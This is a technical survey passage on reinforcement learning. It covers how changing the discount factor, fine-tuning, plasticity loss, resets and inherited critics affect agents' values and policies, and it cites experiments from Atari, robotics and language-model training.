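Romoff and colleagues designed TD(Δ) to learn long horizons faster, and they describe access to shorter ones as a side benefit. By default, each gamma in their series has twice the effective horizon of the one before. They prove that, when values are a weighted sum of fixed features, TD(Δ) can produce exactly the same total as ordinary learning, provided that the starting values match, every component has the same learning rate, and the settings for multi-step targets are suitably matched. Any gain in speed must therefore come from treating the components differently, for example by giving short horizons a higher learning rate.

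A network can instead take gamma as an input. In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) train one network on many discount factors at once. For each transition, they pick a set of gammas, compute a separate target for each one and use all the targets to update the shared weights. Changing the input gamma then changes the horizon.

Long-horizon values are usually larger, so their errors could dominate the updates to the shared weights. Sherstan and colleagues therefore multiply each error by 1 − gamma. When they trained the network to predict a simple repeating signal, this scaling improved the short-horizon predictions but made the long-horizon ones worse.

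They also tested the method on a robot arm that a person steered around a wire maze for about 12 minutes. The network predicted the arm's sensor readings, and they compared its errors with those of predictors that each learned a single gamma.

| Gamma | Error with gamma as an input | Error with a separate predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,025 | 1,124 |
| 0.967 | 602 | 822 |
| 0.983 | 379 | 440 |
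| 0.99 | 273 | 253 |

On Atari, Sherstan and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards over many horizons, using features from the networks of agents that had already finished training. Its predictions were only slightly less accurate than those of predictors for a single gamma. A developer might therefore be able to keep an old agent's features and train a new output for a shorter horizon. These experiments tested only prediction, with fixed policies, so they don't show how behavior would change if an agent began to act on the short-horizon values.

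Lowering gamma doesn't erase the old values in either design. The long-horizon components of TD(Δ) remain available if the developer keeps them. A gamma-net can still produce long-horizon estimates, but these may drift if training no longer includes them.

### Discount factors that change with the state

Some agents learn their own discount factor. AdaGamma, a method by Wang and colleagues, adds a small network that chooses a discount factor between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The critic uses that value in its targets.

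Training this small network to reduce the gap between the critic's estimate and its target, r + γ(s)V(s′), can go wrong because γ(s) is part of the target. The network can shrink the gap by lowering γ(s), which makes the target depend less on uncertain later values. When Wang and colleagues trained a network this way on a simulated navigation task, gamma ended up averaging 0.911, close to the minimum, and hardly varied between states.

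AdaGamma avoids this by comparing r + γ(s)V(s′) with a return that covers several real steps and uses a separate reference gamma. The network can't change that return directly, so lowering gamma is no longer an easy way to reduce the error. On the same task, gamma averaged 0.971 and varied about 15 times as much between states.

A low gamma reduced scores much more on some tasks than on others. One alternative method for learning gamma settled at 0.9 everywhere. It scored 27.3 on the navigation task, compared with 27.8 for a constant gamma of 0.99. On the simulated humanoid control task, it scored 616, compared with 5,371 for the constant gamma and 6,908 for AdaGamma. A constant gamma equal to AdaGamma's average also did worse than AdaGamma, which suggests the variation between states matters.

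Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma on a delivery company's coupon recommendations, with about a million users over four weeks. Users in the AdaGamma group placed more orders on average than those in the group using the same algorithm without it, while both groups received nearly the same overall coupon discount.

Gamma can also vary by design. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a form of tabular Q-learning still converges when gamma depends on the time step and the transition. Gamma can exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the total weight of future rewards stays bounded and the weight of very distant rewards shrinks to zero.

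No published experiment appears to have lowered the gamma of a trained deep agent and measured how its old values decayed. The failed version of AdaGamma may come closest. By default, AdaGamma trains for 100,000 steps with a gamma of 0.98 before adjusting it. If the failed runs did the same, their effective horizon shrank from 50 steps to about 11 while the critic and actor kept their weights. Their final score was 26.4, only slightly lower than AdaGamma's 27.2. But Wang and colleagues tracked gamma and the scores, not how quickly the critic's values adjusted.

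A direct test could compare a DQN agent trained at a discount factor of 0.99 and then at 0.9 with an agent trained at 0.9 from the start. Tracking both agents' Q-values and preferred actions on the same set of states would show whether the first agent's old values and old preferences disappear at the same rate. The set should include states that the retrained agent no longer visits, because a network is most likely to behave differently from a table in those states.

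## What a fine-tuned network keeps and forgets

A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so fine-tuning can change the values of states that the agent no longer visits. An old value may stay the same, end up close to correct by accident, or become one that neither the old training nor the new training would have produced. The actor also shares weights across states, so the agent can lose skills that it needs in states it hasn't reached yet.

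### How an update in one state changes another

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formula for this side effect, which they call churn. When an update corrects the Q-value of one state-action pair, the Q-value of any other pair changes by approximately

step size × overlap × error

The error is the difference between the target and the estimate at the updated state-action pair. The overlap is the dot product of the two Q-values' gradients. It is large if both values depend on the same weights in the same way, zero if they depend on different weights, and negative if an update that raises one value lowers the other.

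In the task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, lowering gamma from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the correct value of every state from 100 to 10. Suppose the agent keeps visiting state A but never returns to state B, and the gradients stay roughly constant. As training lowers A's value by 90, B's value falls by 90 times the relative overlap, which is the overlap between A and B divided by A's overlap with itself.

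| Relative overlap | B's value once A's has fallen from 100 to 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 145 |

With an overlap of 0, the network behaves like a table, so training on A leaves B's value unchanged. With an overlap of 1, training on A also corrects B's value without any visits to B, but only because both needed the same correction. If B's old value of 100 had come from an immediate reward of 100, it would still have been right at the new gamma, and training on A would have made it wrong.

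These side effects accumulate. According to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, an agent like DQN changes its greedy action about a million times in each state over about ten million updates. Classic table-based planning methods changed it about once per state in small worlds. DQN's rate dropped sharply when a linear model replaced deep learning.

In actor-critic agents, the accidental changes can compound. Tang and Berseth show that an accidental change in the critic alters the direction of the actor's updates, and an accidental change in the actor alters the actions that the critic evaluates next. Their remedy is to penalize each update for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of data. During fine-tuning, this penalty would presumably also slow the loss of old values in the states that the second batch covers.

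Critics may share less between states than other networks do. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that learning from bootstrapped targets tends to produce networks that generalize poorly, because an update for one state has little effect on others. Supervised learning seems to have the opposite effect. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis of the updates. An inherited critic may therefore behave somewhat more like a lookup table than one would expect from its shared weights, and its old values may last longer in states the agent no longer visits.

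### Losing a skill before it is needed

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) divides the states of a pre-trained agent's new task into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only by getting through the CLOSE ones. Because the network's weights are shared across states, training on CLOSE states can worsen the agent's behavior in FAR states, and the agent gets no experience there to correct this while it trains on CLOSE states.

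This happens in two situations. In a state coverage gap, the agent has learned to handle FAR states but not CLOSE ones, like a robot that can pick up an object but can't open the drawer it lies in. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that handles both. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the FAR states, and it forgets how to act there while it corrects its behavior nearer the start.

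A world with two states can produce the first gap. A single number, θ, sets the whole policy: the agent leaves the first state with probability θ and stays in the second with probability 2|θ − 0.5|. The reward is 1 for entering the second state or staying in it and −1 for going back, and gamma is 0.9. The best policy is θ = 1, which gives the first state a value of 10. An agent pre-trained only in the second state has θ = 0, so it always stays there but never leaves the first state. Fine-tuning raises θ so that the agent leaves the first state more often, but this also makes it less likely to stay in the second. Training gets stuck at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays in the second state only 78 percent of the time and the first state has a value of 2.22. A table with a separate probability for each state would reach 10.

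Wołczyk and colleagues then tested three larger tasks. In NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon, they started from a network trained to imitate a rule-based bot. The network scored about 5,200 points but rarely left the first level. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, they pre-trained an agent from Room 7 onward and then had it play from Room 1. The third task was a sequence of four jobs for a simulated robot arm: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling out a peg and pushing an object around a wall. The pre-trained agent could do only the last two.

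The paper compares plain fine-tuning with several methods for retaining old skills. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy. Behavioral cloning penalizes the new policy for departing from the old behavior in a stored set of states from pre-training. Kickstarting applies the same kind of penalty in the states the agent currently visits. These are the average scores in NetHack.

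| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pre-trained network, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| From scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioral cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning cut the agent's score by almost 90 percent, leaving it slightly worse than an agent with no pre-training. Fine-tuning the same starting network with kickstarting doubled its score.

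On the robot tasks, plain fine-tuning was about as slow as training from scratch, while the agent with behavioral cloning completed all four jobs 80 percent of the time. Wołczyk and colleagues also varied how many new jobs came before the two old ones. They measured transfer on a scale where 0 means pre-training didn't speed up learning and 1 is the maximum. For pushing an object around a wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one new job before the old ones and 0 with four. With behavioral cloning, the score stayed above 0.9 throughout. When the two old jobs came first in the sequence, plain fine-tuning caused no forgetting.

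A little forgetting can make an agent fail. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the robot's policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions for pushing an object around the wall, but its success rate was already zero. When the agent relearned the task, the later layers of its policy network and its critic did not return to their old activity patterns, so it had apparently found a new solution. In Montezuma's Revenge, success in Room 7 fell while the agent practised elsewhere. It began to recover when the agent returned to the room after about 20 million steps, but never reached its original level.

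The best retention method depends on which states the agent is at risk of forgetting how to handle. Kickstarting failed in the two tasks with a state coverage gap because it made the agent copy the old policy in CLOSE states, where that policy had not been trained. Behavioral cloning rehearsed the old policy only in FAR states, so the agent was free to learn in the CLOSE ones. Even 100 stored examples helped the robot considerably.

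None of these methods protected the critic. Wołczyk and colleagues reason that an agent uses its critic only during training, so forgetting in the critic doesn't directly harm performance, although preserving it might speed up relearning. In NetHack, imitation had trained only a policy, so they had no old critic to preserve and had to train a value output for 500 million steps before fine-tuning. The doubled score is therefore evidence that keeping old behavior helps, but it doesn't show whether keeping old values would have helped. They also warn that retention can hinder an agent if the old policy is poor, as it might be after a change of gamma.

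NetHack includes Sokoban levels, box-pushing puzzles that give no immediate reward but unlock useful equipment. The plain fine-tuned agent forgot how to solve them and pursued quicker gains. Its discount factor was 0.999999, which gives an effective horizon of a million steps. An agent can therefore lose far-sighted behavior even when its training objective is far-sighted.

### Why some training stays close to the old policy

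A fine-tuned network may forget less if its training examples come from its own behavior. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared supervised training on example answers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt. When both methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

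One test of what predicts forgetting used a small image classifier that could be trained many times. The classifier had learned to recognise clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones, and was then fine-tuned only on the digits. The best predictor of how much worse it became at recognising clothes was the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the digits. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34 and 58 percent. In the language models, where the measurements were noisier, KL divergence explained 71 percent.

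An invented example shows why learning from its own answers keeps a model's divergence small. Suppose the model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer the rest of the time. If it samples its own answers and learns from the correct ones, it will give A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. It is now always right and still favors A by four to one. If it learns instead from a teacher who always writes B, it is also always right but never gives A. Its KL divergence from the old model is then 2.30, compared with 0.69 in the first case. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first result is the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest optimal policy that the model can represent. The proofs measure the divergence in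 the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting, but both directions were good predictors in the classifier.

Their experiments support this explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on other models' correct and incorrect answers caused about as much as ordinary supervised training. When they gave the classifier labels chosen to minimize the divergence, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

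In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently traced reinforcement learning's advantage to learning from the model's own answers. The model also forgot much less under supervised training when it generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. In a simulation, however, the advantage depended on the shape of the policy. When a single bell curve represented both old and new knowledge, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge and supervised training lost 0.64. With a separate curve for each, supervised training lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing.

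A model trained with reinforcement learning can still forget a lot over a series of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-and-text model on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts.

| Method | Average accuracy right after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
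| Supervised training | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| Their method, CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO caused about half as much forgetting as supervised training. Penalizing divergence on the current task helped this model somewhat but gave no consistent benefit across model sizes. Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty has to apply to the old tasks' data, since that is where forgetting occurs. Behavioral cloning had the same advantage over kickstarting in the robot tasks. CPO needs no old data. It restrains the weights that changed most during earlier tasks, and restraining as many random weights barely helped.

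These results concern policies and don't show how long old Q-values last. GRPO has no critic, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test agents that learn online from a replay buffer, as DQN does. For agents trained by policy gradients, the results suggest that old behavior tends to persist wherever the new reward doesn't favor an alternative.

### When early training makes a network hard to change

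Early training can also have a lasting effect on a network. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) had an agent collect 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot and make 100,000 updates on them before continuing as normal. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

Such an agent may already have the data it needs. In a second experiment, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates per step in the environment. When Nikishin and colleagues gave its replay buffer to a new network with random weights, that network learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance.

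Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn from new data. It can make an inherited critic retain old values longer than a table would. Nikishin and colleagues found that after a critic's values diverged to extreme levels, they had still not returned to normal hundreds of thousands of steps later.

Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *AltNet* (2025) describes the cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a unified theory and a remedy based on it, Sample Weight Decay. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causal mechanisms as unclear. Grieco and colleagues studied PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and found that the amount of randomness in the agent's actions significantly affects how much plasticity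 the agent loses.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, measured plasticity directly. At intervals during training, they added random offsets to a network's own predictions and measured how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. This ability declined most early in training, so a developer who reuses a fully trained critic may be starting with a network that has already undergone most of its plasticity loss.

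Earlier work found that plasticity matters more in the critic than in the actor, and that fitting targets far from zero is especially harmful. A critic that has learned long-horizon values near 100 might therefore be slow to learn a new value of 10.

### What a reset removes and what it leaves

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to give the last layers of the network new random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tested it on three agents. SPR plays Atari games, SAC controls simulated robots using measurements such as joint positions, and DrQ controls them using camera images. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs.

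| Agent | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | all | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The last layer of a Q-network, the value read-out, turns the features computed by earlier layers into Q-values. Resetting it removes the old estimates in every state, including states the agent no longer visits. The earlier layers keep their features, and the replay buffer keeps the old transitions for the new read-out to learn from. In one robot task, agents regained their previous performance within a few thousand steps of a full reset, but emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

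A reset can leave some of the old agent's influence in place if it excludes the target network or the actor. Nikishin and colleagues reset both in SAC and DrQ. The old features may also fit the old objective better than the new one, since the network learned them to predict long-horizon values.

Some methods use old values to guide the agent through a reset. *AltNet* describes an earlier method, Reset Deep Ensembles, that trains several networks and resets them one at a time. Each network proposes an action, and the critic of the oldest network determines how much weight each proposal gets, so old values still influence the agent's choices after most of its networks have been reset.

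Resets also reduce the benefit of pre-training. When Wołczyk and colleagues reset the last layer of both the policy and the critic before fine-tuning the robot agent, every method did worse than without the reset. Agents that used behavioral cloning or elastic weight consolidation still learned faster than a network with random weights, so part of the benefit of pre-training came from the features alone.

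Newer results suggest that developers shouldn't combine every remedy. Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC agents on three simulated robot tasks and added noise to their observations or actions. Resets every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and their overall advantage grew as observations became noisier. Adding layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale, made resets less effective at every level of observation noise, although it helped when the noise was in the actions. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because the critic's Q-values diverged, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity.

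## How an inherited critic steers the policy

In an actor-critic agent, old value estimates change behavior only through the actor's updates, so their influence depends on how those updates use the critic. An update can subtract the critic's value estimate from an observed return, add the critic's estimate for the next state to the latest reward, or move the actor's actions in whatever direction the critic rates higher.

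In the first fork from Samiei and colleagues, turning left gives a reward of 10 immediately and turning right gives 200 after four steps. Suppose a new actor picks each branch half the time, and its critic comes from an agent with a gamma of 0.9 that always turned right. At a new gamma of 0.2 or 0, left is better. The table shows the average first update to the actor's log-odds of turning left, before the critic has relearned anything. A negative number means the update makes the actor more likely to turn right.

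| Use of the old critic | New gamma 0.2 | New gamma 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from observed returns | 2.42 | 2.50 |
| Added to the latest reward | −4.79 | 2.50 |
| Followed directly | −30.31 | −30.31 |

### Subtracting the critic from observed returns

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when it turned out well and less likely when it turned out badly. A basic update is proportional to

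∇ log π(a|s) × (G − V(s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the actor's weights that makes the action more likely, and G is the observed return. V(s) is a baseline, the return the agent would expect from state s before choosing an action.

The baseline has no effect on the average update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof, which averages the baseline's contribution over all actions:

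Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) V(s) = V(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = V(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, so the probabilities cancel. The second works because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. V(s) can be any number, including one learned under another gamma, as long as it is the same for every action. The proof doesn't cover a frozen critic that a developer builds into the reward, because its values are then part of G.

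An old baseline can still make the updates very noisy. At the fork, with a new gamma of 0.2, the observed returns are 10 for left and 0.32 for right, while the old critic's baseline is 131.22. Both returns are far below the baseline, so each update makes the action just taken less likely. An update after turning left changes the log-odds of left by −60.61, and one after turning right changes them by +65.45. The second change is slightly larger, so the average favors left by the correct 2.42, but it takes about 680 samples for the typical error of that average to fall to 2.42. With the correct baseline of 5.16, every update is exactly 2.42.

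If the old values are too low instead, every action looks better than expected, and each update makes the action just taken more likely. The average update is still correct, but a few early samples can push the actor strongly toward the actions it happened to try.

Noise alone can ruin a trained policy. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play FrozenLake, a small grid game on slippery ice. They used complete observed returns, so the critic was only a baseline. After the model had learned the game, they trained it for another 150 steps while adding random noise to every value estimate. The success rate fell steadily as they increased the noise, and it collapsed when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, compared with an average value size of about 0.5. PPO, the training method they used, limits the size of each policy change, so the proof applies only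 approximately, but the added noise did not favor any action over another.

A baseline that depends on the action is more dangerous. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that such a baseline cannot be moved outside the sum over actions, so its bias may not cancel. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 now and on every later step, while B always gives 0. With a new gamma of 0, A is better. But if the developer subtracts old Q-values learned with a gamma of 0.9, A scores 1 − 10 = −9 and B scores 0, so the actor learns to choose B.

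### Adding the critic's value of the next state

Many actor-critic methods don't wait for the complete return. They estimate an action's advantage, how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, as

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The last term is a baseline, but γV(s′) depends on the action through the state it leads to. At the fork, with a new gamma of 0.2, the old critic again makes turning right look worth 29.16 instead of 0.32. The average update pushes the actor toward turning right, and more samples only make it follow this wrong direction more reliably.

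The bias lasts until the critic relearns the values of the next states. One full sweep lowers the 29.16 to 6.48, and the actor's updates then favor left. Those updates also have to undo what the actor learned from the wrong values.

When γ is 0, the TD error r + γV(s′) − V(s) reduces to r − V(s). The old critic then acts only as a baseline, even if it has learned nothing since the change.

Most implementations of PPO use an estimate in between, called generalized advantage estimation, which is the weighted sum of one-step errors that OpenAI Five used. The weights shrink by a factor of γλ per step, where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, only the one-step advantage is left, and if λ is 1, the later value estimates cancel and the sum is the observed return minus V(s).

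At the fork, a λ of 0.95 is enough to correct the direction of the update. Turning right then appears to be worth 2.11, well below 10, and the average update is 1.97 toward left. In longer tasks, the final reward has less influence on early steps. When a language model writes an answer, the reward usually arrives at the end and gamma is usually 1. With a λ of 0.95, a word fragment 100 steps before the end receives less than 1 percent of that reward. Almost everything else in its advantage comes from changes in the critic's values.

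### Following the critic's own gradient

DDPG and SAC, two methods for continuous actions such as motor torques, give the critic still more influence. The critic estimates Q(s, a), and the update changes the action in the direction that raises this estimate. For DDPG, the actor's update is proportional to

∇ₐ Q(s, a) × ∇ μ(s)

where μ(s) is the action the actor chooses and ∇ₐ Q is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes. No observed reward appears in this formula. Rewards reach the actor only after they have changed the critic, so lowering gamma to 0 doesn't immediately remove the old critic's influence.

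Suppose a vehicle has a throttle between 0 and 1. The old Q-value is highest at 0.8, the new reward is highest at 0.2, and the two curves have the same shape. Gamma is 0, and training updates the critic equally at every throttle setting. When half the old error remains, the Q-value is highest at 0.5, so the actor moves there. With a step size of 0.1, the peak is at 0.49 after seven updates per setting and at 0.206 after 44.

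In practice, training corrects the critic mostly near actions the agent has tried. As with a table of values, the agent therefore tries overrated throttle settings and corrects their values, but it may never try underrated ones. Critics pre-trained on recorded robot data have the same problem with actions missing from the recordings.

DDPG's actor follows the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action, so adding 50 to every Q-value doesn't change its updates. Doubling every Q-value doubles the slopes, but the same actions still have the highest values. SAC is more sensitive to scale because its actor is also rewarded for randomness. If the Q-values are scaled too high, they outweigh that reward and the policy becomes too deterministic, as it does for a Boltzmann agent.

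### Actions with the same immediate reward

When gamma is 0, many choices are between actions of equal value. Most moves in a board game, for example, give no immediate reward. If every action in a state gives the same reward r, then r − V(s) is also the same for every action, so by the proof above, the average policy-gradient update is zero.

Suppose the left branch of the fork gives its reward of 10 one step later, so that both branches start with a reward of 0. An inherited actor turns right 90 percent of the time, and the new gamma is 0. Both turns are equally good under the new objective, so it doesn't correct the actor's preference for right. If the critic's value for the fork is already 0, every update there is zero and the actor keeps turning right at the same rate.

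An old critic makes this preference less stable. With a baseline of 131.22, each sample produces a large update to the actor. Each right turn makes turning right a little less likely, while each of the rarer left turns makes it much more likely. These changes cancel on average, but over a limited number of samples the preference drifts at random until the baseline has fallen. Any preference that remains when the actions are tied therefore comes from the old actor, and an outdated critic can help erase it.

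Other parts of the training can also break ties. Updates in other states can change the preference through shared weights. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing at random, pushes the actor toward turning each way half the time, while a penalty for departing from the old policy would preserve the preference. Some developers leave out the entropy bonus, as Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) did in *EasyPPO*, a study of how to keep PPO stable for language models.

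A Q-learning agent facing the same tie loses its old preference. It inherits Q-values of 9 for left and 131.22 for right, and both should now be 0. With a step size of 0.1, the value of right falls below that of left after the agent has tried right 26 times. A greedy agent then alternates between the branches while both values approach 0. The preference disappears because Q-learning learns each action's value separately, while the policy-gradient agent learns only from differences between actions.

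Ties also stall language-model training. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers fail or all succeed. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. With GRPO, it solved 46 of 89 test tasks after both 10 and 20 training steps. They attribute this lack of improvement partly to ties and partly to the resources needed to attempt each long task several times. They switched to PPO, whose critic can supply a baseline from a single attempt.

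### Critics that start as reward models

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). PPO's critic estimates the final reward from each unfinished answer. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, a network that scores finished answers, since both networks take text as input and output a number.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that an inherited critic can teach a model to stop reasoning too early. They trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Soon after training began, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answer, which was unlikely to favor short responses, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

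The reward model had learned to score only complete answers. It gave lower scores to unfinished ones, and the lowest to the earliest parts of an answer. The estimated value therefore rose as the policy wrote, even when the reasoning made no progress. A correct critic would have predicted roughly the same final reward throughout an average answer.

Each rise added a positive amount to the advantage. With a λ of 0.95, the advantage of a token far from the end includes the equivalent of about 20 typical rises, while that of a token with ten rises left includes about eight. Yuan and colleagues measured this pattern and concluded that the preference for early tokens led to shorter answers.

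Their remedy has two parts. Before the main training, they keep the policy fixed, have it generate answers, and train the critic on the actual final rewards until its predictions are accurate. During the main training, they use a λ of 1 for the critic's targets and keep 0.95 for the actor's advantages. Together, these changes raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0.

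When the actor's λ is below 1, an inaccurate critic can bias the update because the values of later states remain in the estimated return. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, describe this as trading variance for bias. The shortened answers are an example of that bias. With a λ of 1 for the actor, the same flawed critic would have been only a baseline, which adds no bias. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can be used in the actor's advantage without adding bias, but their derivation removes only V(s) for the current state, not the values of later states.

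Some methods rely on the critic even more. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained language models to decide when to use a search engine or run code. They split each attempt into segments, such as writing a query or extracting facts from the results. Every segment except the last has an advantage of V(s′) − V(s). If the critic's estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7 after a search, the search gets an advantage of +0.4 even if the final answer is wrong.

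Without prior critic training, Kumar and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources. The untrained critic's predicted success rates were off by 0.238 on average, compared with 0.043 after training on a selected mix of easy and hard questions. Biased advantages may not fully explain the lower score, because the actor and critic shared most of their network, and Kumar and colleagues warn that an untrained critic's updates can damage the shared part.

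### Training the critic before the actor

A critic warm-up trains the critic for a while before the actor starts to change. Researchers usually judge the result by explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

The critic's explained variance is 1 if it predicts every return perfectly and 0 if its prediction is constant. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions from the returns increases their variance.

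Even a perfect value function usually scores below 1, because the same state can lead to different returns. Pan and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation. Let B be the variance of the true values between states, R the variance of returns around those values, and A the variance of the critic's errors. If the errors are independent of the randomness in the returns, explained variance is

(B − A) / (B + R)

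If B is 1 and R is 3, a perfect critic scores only 0.25. The score's sign is more informative than its size, because the score is positive exactly when the critic's errors vary less than the true values do.

Explained variance doesn't detect a constant offset in an inherited critic's estimates. Adding 50 to every estimate leaves the variance of the errors unchanged, so the explained variance stays the same, but policy gradient estimates that use the critic as a baseline become much noisier. A critic trained with a longer horizon may make this kind of error in a task with steady rewards.

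Yang and colleagues reused a critic after changing both the tasks and the reward. They first trained an actor and a critic on about 14,600 terminal tasks that gave a reward only for complete success. They then loaded only the critic's weights into a new run with 15,000 other tasks, where the reward was the number of passed checks divided by 20. The critic was ready for use after two rounds of recalibration.

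In the new run, explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, it started at −33.6, meaning the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times the variance of the returns, and it stayed negative for 30 of 58 recorded steps. But the two runs used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may explain only part of the difference.

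A better critic did not always produce a better policy. When Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate in smaller runs, explained variance first became positive at step 30 instead of step 50, but the rewards stayed flat. In their main setup, γ and λ were both 1, so the critic was only a baseline, and reducing its noise can't add information that the rewards lack.

Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence that warm-up helps. They trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and on FrozenLake. On Sokoban, explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 steps, while the actor's updates were unusually large and its success rate was low and unstable. They then tried two changes:

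- For the first 50 steps on Sokoban, or 25 on FrozenLake, they replaced the critic's estimates with the average return of the batch. The critic kept training in the background.
- In separate runs, they trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the first actor update.

Both changes made learning faster and more stable in both games. The first is the cleaner test because it gives the critic no extra training. It improves the policy only by keeping the critic out of the actor's updates while the critic's estimates are poor.

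At every step, EVPO uses the critic as the baseline if explained variance is positive and the batch average otherwise. On Sokoban, it reached a success rate of 60 percent, compared with 31 percent for PPO and 16 percent for GRPO. On mathematics problems, it reached 42 percent, compared with 38 percent for GRPO and 37 percent for PPO. With an inherited critic, EVPO would use the batch average until the old values predicted differences in the new returns. It would not detect a critic whose values were all too high by the same amount.

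The data for a warm-up can also come from policies other than the one about to be trained. Shen and colleagues compared two critics for a 35-billion-parameter language model. One learned from the initial policy's answers, and the other learned from answers collected in earlier experiments from policies of different strengths.

| | Initial policy only | Policies of different strengths |
|---|---|---|
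| Answers used to train the critic | 65,536 | 327,680 |
| Tokens in those answers | 0.74 billion | 7.08 billion |
| Average benchmark score after 1,600 actor updates | 79.86 | 80.78 |

The critic trained on broader data predicted returns better early in training, but the other critic largely caught up as it learned from new answers. Final scores differed by less than one point. The broader critic also had almost ten times as much data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

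Variety in the critic's training data should help because a critic trained only on the initial policy's answers can easily learn that very long answers fail. Only 5 percent of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62 percent for the policy after 1,600 updates. The critic's predictions for long answers would therefore be accurate at first but become wrong as the policy improves, even though the reward and gamma stay the same.

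Shen and colleagues kept the critic's influence through bootstrapping small by choosing λ according to the answer's length. The final reward then keeps about half its weight at the start of an answer of any length. With a fixed λ of 0.95, it would keep almost none at the start of a long answer.

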